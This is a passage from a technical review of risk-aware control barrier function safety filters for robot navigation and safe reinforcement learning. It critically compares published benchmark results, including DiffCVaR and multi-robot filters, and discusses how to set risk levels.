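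| Filter | Success | Closest distance | Distance from path | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal filter only | 67% | 6.3 m | 3.9 m | 22 ms |
| CVaR filter only, no slack | 98% | 11.3 m | 4.2 m | 56 ms |
| Adaptive risk level | 84% | 7.3 m | 5.0 m | 77 ms |
| Switching on bad steps | 96% | 8.3 m | 3.6 m | 26 ms |
| Switching on solver failure | 94% | 7.1 m | 3.2 m | 24 ms |

Switching kept most of the strict filter's success rate and took less than half the computing time. It is less clear that this result is due to CVaR. Besides the CVaR constraint, the strict filter requires r ≥ −s for each of 100 sampled pairs of car and pedestrian positions. If every sample meets this requirement, their CVaR does too, so the CVaR constraint is redundant. As printed, the strict filter must meet the requirement even for the worst sample, which would explain why it stayed so far from pedestrians.

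The third row is a poor test of Wang and colleagues' method. It leaves out the enlarged radius and treats the levels, from 0.01 to 0.5, as confidence levels. By Chang and colleagues' formula, these correspond to tail levels between 0.99 and 0.5, so the filter could never be very cautious.

### An order of work for setting β

An engineer should choose an acceptable probability of the robot leaving the safe set during a whole run, then derive β from the horizon bound. For a 5 per cent chance over the 131 steps of an average crossing in the study by Wang and colleagues, β is about 0.0004, or 0.00008 per obstacle if five share it equally. With normal noise of 5 centimetres, lowering β from 0.01 to 0.00008 increases the deduction only from 13 centimetres to about 20. The study's simulator cuts the noise off at 15 centimetres along each axis, so planning for the worst case would require about the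 same deduction.

The next task is to run the filter at this β in simulation and record how often it is infeasible, counting both steps and runs, and what the robot does when that happens. With the enlarged radius and β = 0.01, 31 per cent of runs had at least one infeasible step, but if these steps were spread evenly, only about 3 in 1,000 steps would be infeasible. A robot that can brake safely to a stop may cope with that rate.

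If the filter is infeasible too often, the engineer should look for the cause before raising β. *On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) separates two causes for systems without noise. In one, no controller could keep the machine in the safe set, so the engineer has to change the set or the machine. In the other, a suitable controller exists but the chosen barrier condition excludes it. In an example from the paper, the safe set is the interval from −1 to 1 and h = 1 − x². The machine can always stay inside, but under one limit on how fast h may fall, the filter has no solution where h is between about 0.30 and 0.82. Doubling the permitted rate removes the problem without changing the safe set.

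With noise, the engineer can run a similar check by computing, at each infeasible step, the highest CVaR of h(x⁺) that any allowed action can achieve. If this value is zero or more, α is too demanding and can be lowered without changing the probability bound. If it is negative, the robot has come too close or is moving too fast, and the barrier function should have made it react earlier. It can do so by including the braking distance, as in the cart-pole test, or enlarging the radius on approach. In *V-OCBF*, whose learned barrier functions account for the input limits, slack stayed close to zero.

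The crowd results support changing the barrier before raising β. Enlarging the radius at β = 0.01 led to more successes and far fewer collisions than raising β to 0.99 with the ordinary radius. If the filter is still infeasible too often, the engineer can raise β, but must then recalculate the probability for the whole run and have the weaker target approved.

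## Using the filter in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a computer learns a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. It runs the policy for many episodes and adjusts it to earn more total reward. Each episode ends at a goal, a failure or a time limit. This process does not keep the policy safe unless the engineer adds a penalty or a constraint.

Engineers can account for tail risk in reinforcement learning in three ways: limit the CVaR of an episode's total cost, add a risk-based barrier filter to a policy after training, or train the policy with the filter in place. Both uses of the filter constrain the distribution of the next state at every step, whereas the limit on total cost constrains one number per episode.

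### Limits on the total cost of an episode

Safe reinforcement learning usually assigns each step a cost as well as a reward, for example a cost of 1 for every step spent in a hazard. Most methods require the mean total cost per episode to stay within a budget, but individual episodes can still exceed it. In an example from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), 90 of 100 episodes have zero cost and the other ten have a total cost of 100 each. The mean is 10, well within a budget of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes averages 100.

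Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, minimised the mean total cost while limiting the CVaR of the same total. The tail here consists of the episodes with the highest total cost. Their algorithm runs the policy several times and then updates the policy, an estimate of the VaR and a multiplier that sets how heavily the tail counts. Episodes that cost more than the VaR get extra weight in the policy update, and the multiplier rises while the CVaR is above its limit. The best action depends on the cost so far, because an extra unit of cost counts for more once the total has passed the VaR. Some versions of the algorithm therefore add a running total to the state.

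*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) presents a current method of this kind. A neural network predicts the quantiles of the future cost for each state and action, and the method penalizes the policy in proportion to the average of the upper quantiles. The multiplier on this penalty rises when the CVaR of recent episode costs exceeds the budget. If the predicted quantiles have a root-mean-square error of e, the CVaR estimate is off by at most e/√β, or about 3.2e at β = 0.1. The method had the lowest cost in 7 of 10 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tests. But Tetteh and Fleming point out that the results tables give mean costs, which do not show whether the tail stayed within the budget.

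Tetteh and Fleming measured tail costs for five standard algorithms that constrain only the mean cost. On three navigation tasks, costs in the worst tenth of episodes were between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Stronger constraints, including CVaR penalties, did not help where hazards were dense, because the policies stopped earning reward before their tail costs came near the budget. Their own CVaR-based method met the tail limit in every training run on three of four locomotion tasks, but on none of four navigation tasks. They tested a version that penalised the mean cost instead on two of the locomotion tasks, and it also met the limit, so the success was not specific to CVaR.

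*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) adds the criticism that CVaR methods have fragile updates because they learn from only the worst fraction of episodes. Sample-based filters have a similar weakness.

Even a perfectly enforced limit on the total does not protect individual steps. With a budget of 25, a policy that spends exactly 25 steps of every episode in a hazard meets the limit at every β. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) object that a car can crash in a single step, whatever its average distance from other traffic. They train an emergency controller to make the probability of never having left the safe set shrink as slowly as possible, while a regular controller minimises the average running cost. For a fixed pair of controllers, that probability eventually shrinks by a constant factor per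 step. If the factor is 0.999, the probability halves about every 700 steps. This criterion directly concerns leaving the safe set, but the factor results from training. The engineer cannot impose it as a limit at each step, as they can with a barrier filter.

### Filtering a trained policy

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), engineers combine barrier filters with learned policies either during training or at deployment. Adding the filter at deployment is simpler. The policy's output becomes the nominal action, and the same filter can work with any policy without retraining the policy.

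The drawback is that the policy was trained without the filter's corrections. Suppose a robot drives straight towards a goal on the far side of a round pillar. At the edge of the safe set, the policy proposes moving forwards, the constraint forbids any movement towards the pillar, and the closest allowed action is to stand still. The policy proposes the same action at the next step, so the robot stays stuck. A sideways slip would free it here, but in other cases the trap is stable, and the robot returns to it after a small push.

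In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) also list endless cycles and unbounded trajectories as possible side effects. For linear systems without a risk measure, they optimise the nominal controller and the filter together, which removed stable traps in obstacle-avoidance simulations.

### Learning a barrier from a value function

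The filter needs a barrier function. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the main challenge is finding a valid one, and that using it is easier. For example, the distance to an obstacle is often not a valid barrier function because it leaves out speed.

Reinforcement learning can supply a barrier function that takes stopping into account. Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy for the task and a second, the backup policy, purely for safety. The backup policy minimises a safety cost c(x), which is never negative and is at least ĉ in every unsafe state. Its value function is the mean discounted total of this cost:

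V(x) = E[c(x₀) + γc(x₁) + γ²c(x₂) + …], starting from x₀ = x

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Because no term is negative, V(x) is at least c(x), and so at least ĉ in every unsafe state. For any threshold ξ below ĉ, the function

h(x) = ξ − V(x)

is therefore negative at every unsafe state. In their 2025 paper, Lederer and colleagues start the sum at k = 1. If x₀ is the current state, this leaves out the current cost, which the argument needs, so it is probably a misprint.

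The value function includes future costs. Suppose the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. A cart is moving so fast that it will enter the unsafe set in three steps whatever it does, and stay there. Its value is 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … = 7.29, so h is already negative for any threshold below 1 while the cart is still in a safe state, and no one has to calculate the cart's braking distance separately.

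A non-negative h still does not prove that the backup policy can keep the cart safe. If the cart will overshoot for only one step, its value three steps earlier is 0.73. With ξ = 0.95, h is 0.22 at that point, then 0.14, 0.05, and −0.05 as the cart crosses the limit. The engineer must also check that the barrier condition holds wherever h ≥ 0. Lederer and colleagues prove in the 2023 paper that the backup policy satisfies an entropic condition for some sufficiently small risk aversion θ, if safety costs can fall fast enough. This is the entropic condition given earlier with α = 0, where the required value is a fixed margin ε. A small θ gives a weak probability bound, but if θ is too large, no action satisfies the condition. The 2023 paper compares this to "neurotic breakdown", a term from risk-sensitive control for a controller too risk-averse to act.

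Training the backup policy involves no risk measure, because standard algorithms can minimise the mean cost. Risk aversion enters only in the filter, so an engineer can change θ without retraining either policy.

The proofs use the exact value function, but the filter uses a neural network's estimate of it. If the estimate is never too low by more than e, lowering the threshold by e keeps every unsafe state outside the set where the estimated h is non-negative. Lowering the threshold also shrinks this set and may leave the filter without a solution at some states in the set.

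The 2023 paper tests the method on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six motorised joints. The task rewards speed, but the safety constraint limits it to 2. The safety cost increases with forward speed, which encourages the backup policy to run backwards. The robot's body mass is uncertain, so the filter estimates the entropic risk from 100 simulated robots with different masses. The results for each setting are averages over three runs of 100 steps. Raising θ or lowering the threshold led to fewer violations and less reward, as expected. With lenient settings, the filtered policy broke the speed limit about as often as the unfiltered one but earned much less reward. Lederer and colleagues conclude that the filter also reduced how far the robot exceeded the limit. The probability bound does not apply to these results because the filter enforced its condition only through a penalty.

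### Filters for a team of robots

When several robots share a space, the barrier function depends on all their positions, and its next value depends on all their actions. A central computer could filter these actions together, but this requires an extra round of communication at every step. In the 2025 paper by Lederer and colleagues, each robot instead has its own filter, with access to the state of the whole team but not to the other robots' upcoming actions.

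With the worst-case filter, a robot looks for the action closest to its nominal one that satisfies the entropic condition whatever its teammates do. If one robot takes such an action, the whole team satisfies the condition. Near the boundary, such an action may not exist, since one robot often cannot compensate for every possible mistake by the others.

The proximity filter keeps each robot close to the backup policy. Suppose the backup policy satisfies the condition with a retention factor of 0.3, while the team needs only 0.1. At h = 2, the backup policy has a surplus of 0.4 in barrier value, which four robots can share equally, 0.1 each. If changing a robot's action by one unit changes the next h by at most one, each robot may deviate from its backup action by up to 0.1. This works because a monotone measure with the translation property falls by at most 0.4 if every outcome falls by at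 most 0.4. The same argument would hold for CVaR. The proximity filter always has a solution, because the backup action satisfies it, but it protects the team only if every robot uses the filter.

Each robot uses the worst-case filter if that filter has a solution, and the proximity filter otherwise. Either some robot has found an action that is safe whatever the other robots do, or every robot is using the proximity filter. The team satisfies the condition in both cases, and the robots never have to tell each other which filter they are using.

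It is harmless for a robot's solver to miss a suitable worst-case action, because the robot then uses the proximity filter. But if the solver misses a dangerous action by a teammate, the robot may wrongly conclude that its own action protects the team.

In the first test, two agents pull a third mass through springs. All three have to approach position 1.75 without passing 2, and the coupling strength is unknown. Over 20 runs, the nominal policy overshot and often broke the limit, while the filtered agents slowed down and stayed within it with high probability. The worst-case filter usually had a solution, and the exceptions were mainly when an agent was close to the limit. Rewards and violations were close to those of a centralised filter.

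In the second test, two to four agents move to the origin while keeping at least 0.2 apart. Averaged over 10 runs, violations fell as θ rose for every team size. Tracking errors stayed about the same for two and three agents but increased for four. As noted in the paper, the method is suitable only for small teams, because every robot needs the full state and the computation for searching over teammates' actions grows quickly with team size.

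These tests do not confirm the guarantee, which was already uninformative under the settings described earlier. Lederer and colleagues also fixed the allowed deviation from the backup action at 0.05 by hand, although according to the proof it should depend on the surplus, which shrinks near the boundary.

### Training through the filter

DiffCVaR, the method of Wang and colleagues from 2026, keeps a CVaR filter in place throughout training. Its policy observes the robot, the goal and the obstacles over the last three time steps. A graph network, which represents the robot and obstacles as connected nodes, turns these observations into three kinds of output:

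- a nominal action, consisting of a forward speed and a turning rate
- a risk level β_i for each obstacle i
- a safety margin ΔR_i that the filter adds to the radius of obstacle i

The filter is a quadratic program with the constraints on mixtures of normal distributions described earlier. It returns the action the robot applies. The reward is 20 for reaching the goal and −20 for a collision, with smaller amounts for progress and small penalties for turning and reversing.

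To improve the policy, the training algorithm has to know how the applied action would change if each output changed slightly. With one linear constraint a·u ≥ b, the answer is simple. If the nominal action satisfies the constraint, the filter returns it unchanged. Otherwise the filter returns

u = u_nom + (b − a·u_nom) a/‖a‖²

A small change in u_nom parallel to the constraint boundary changes the applied action by the same amount, while a change towards or away from the boundary has no effect. Changing the risk level or the margin changes b, which moves the boundary. On the slippery floor, for example, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the longest allowed stride from 12 to 16 centimetres, but proposing a stride of 60 centimetres instead of 50 leaves the applied stride the same. With several constraints the formula is more complicated, but the training algorithm can still calculate the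 derivatives.

The risk levels and margins affect the applied action only when the filter intervenes, so the policy learns about them only from those steps. Training also does little to correct the policy's unsafe proposals, because the filter corrects them anyway. A policy trained this way may depend on its filter, and an engineer should not assume that the policy is safe without it.

Wang and colleagues describe the risk levels as a way to adjust how much risk the robot tolerates as danger changes, but the policy has limited freedom to set them. The levels for the three nearest obstacles must total 0.5, so the policy can only become more cautious about one obstacle by becoming less cautious about another. To be more cautious about all three, it has to raise the margins.

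The margins can also have a larger effect than β_i. If the standard deviation of an obstacle's velocity is 0.2 metres per second in every direction, splitting the risk equally makes the filter act as if the obstacle were approaching 0.3 metres per second faster than expected. Setting β_i to 0.05 raises this to 0.4, and setting it to 0.4 lowers it to 0.2. The margin can reach at least 1.5 times the combined radius of the robot and obstacle, which is more than 0.6 metres.

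### Success rates in simulated crowds

Wang and colleagues trained the policy among 20 obstacles, each with a radius of 0.4 metres and a speed between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second. The obstacles did not cooperate with the robot and could turn suddenly left or right. The tests used 10 random seeds with 50 episodes each. The table gives the success rates in this setting and in a harder one with 30 obstacles. A dash marks methods left out of the second comparison.

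| Method | 20 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR filter, adaptive level (2025 method) | 52.0% | – |
| CVaR filter, fixed level | 54.6% | 40.4% |
| Plain barrier filter | 57.0% | – |
| Learned policy, no filter | 58.2% | 42.4% |
| Learned policy, CVaR filter added afterwards | 65.0% | 48.2% |
| BarrierNet | 83.2% | – |
| DiffCVaR | 97.0% | 88.2% |

On their own, the CVaR filters did no better than the plain filter, which ignores uncertainty. The 2.4-point difference between the plain filter and the fixed-level CVaR filter is within sampling error for 500 episodes per method, so it is not evidence that CVaR did harm. Wang and colleagues attribute the low success rates of all these filters to infeasibility. In a dense crowd of uncooperative obstacles, the robot often has no action that satisfies the constraints, and a better risk measure does not change that.

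Adding the CVaR filter to a trained policy helped more consistently. It gained 6.8 points for the learned policy in the table and 5.0 and 15.0 points for two versions of CrowdNav++. No trained policy was paired with a plain filter, so these gains may come from filtering in general rather than from CVaR.

BarrierNet also trains its policy through a filter but assumes that obstacles move predictably. It reached 83.2 per cent, far more than any policy with a filter added afterwards. DiffCVaR's lead over BarrierNet is too large to be due to chance, but DiffCVaR also learns risk levels and margins, so its treatment of uncertainty may not explain all of the lead. Unfortunately, BarrierNet, the strongest competitor, was not included in the test with 30 obstacles or in a test with larger obstacles. In the latter, DiffCVaR reached 95.2 per cent and the policy with a filter added afterwards reached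 58.2 per cent.

A second set of results separates some of DiffCVaR's components, again with 20 obstacles.

| Version of DiffCVaR | Success | Collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned risk levels and margins | 97.0% | 2.6% | 14.42 s |
| Fixed risk levels, learned margins | 92.0% | 7.6% | 13.00 s |
| Learned risk levels, fixed margins | 85.4% | 14.0% | 13.01 s |
| Both fixed | 84.8% | 14.4% | 12.82 s |
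| No filter | 80.4% | 19.6% | 6.36 s |

Learning the margins raised the success rate by 7.2 points when the risk levels were fixed. Learning the risk levels added another 5.0 points when the margins were also learned, but only 0.6 when the margins were fixed. This is consistent with the limited freedom that the risk levels give the policy. Similarly, enlarging the safety radius accounted for much of the improvement in the 2025 study.

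The last row suggests that much of DiffCVaR's success comes from its graph network. Without any filter, the policy with the graph network reached 80.4 per cent, compared with 58.2 per cent for the ordinary learned policy in the first table. If the two policies differ only in how they process their observations, the graph network accounts for 22 of the 39 points between the ordinary policy and DiffCVaR. Training with the filter accounts for the other 17, and it reduced collisions from 19.6 to 2.6 per cent.

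Three comparisons would show more clearly where those 17 points come from. The first would add the filter to the graph-network policy only after training, to measure the benefit of training them together. The second would keep the filter in the simulator during training but not pass gradients through it, which is possible because reinforcement learning can treat a filter as part of the environment. The third would replace CVaR with the mean and leave the rest of DiffCVaR unchanged. Without this third comparison, the contribution of CVaR remains unknown.

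### Travel times and known noise

Wang and colleagues report two average times for DiffCVaR, 6.86 and 14.42 seconds, with returns (discounted total rewards) of 2.38 and 3.21 respectively. The success and collision rates are identical, and the differences are not explained. If the longer time is correct, the robot takes more than twice as long as it does without a filter, and the claim that DiffCVaR remains efficient is hard to defend. The test with 30 obstacles supports the longer time, since DiffCVaR averages 16.25 seconds there and the other methods about 6 to 7. However, these averages cover only successful runs, which favours methods that succeed mainly in easy episodes.

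In the comparison of components, the version without a filter had the most collisions but also the highest return, 3.31. This is probably because discounting makes an early arrival worth more than a late one.

All of these tests took place in simulation, with known noise parameters. Wang and colleagues suggest that a learned predictor could supply these parameters on a real robot, but its errors would affect both the constraints and the training. The two out-of-distribution tests, with more and larger obstacles, did not change the motion model. The published results also do not show how often the filter used slack.
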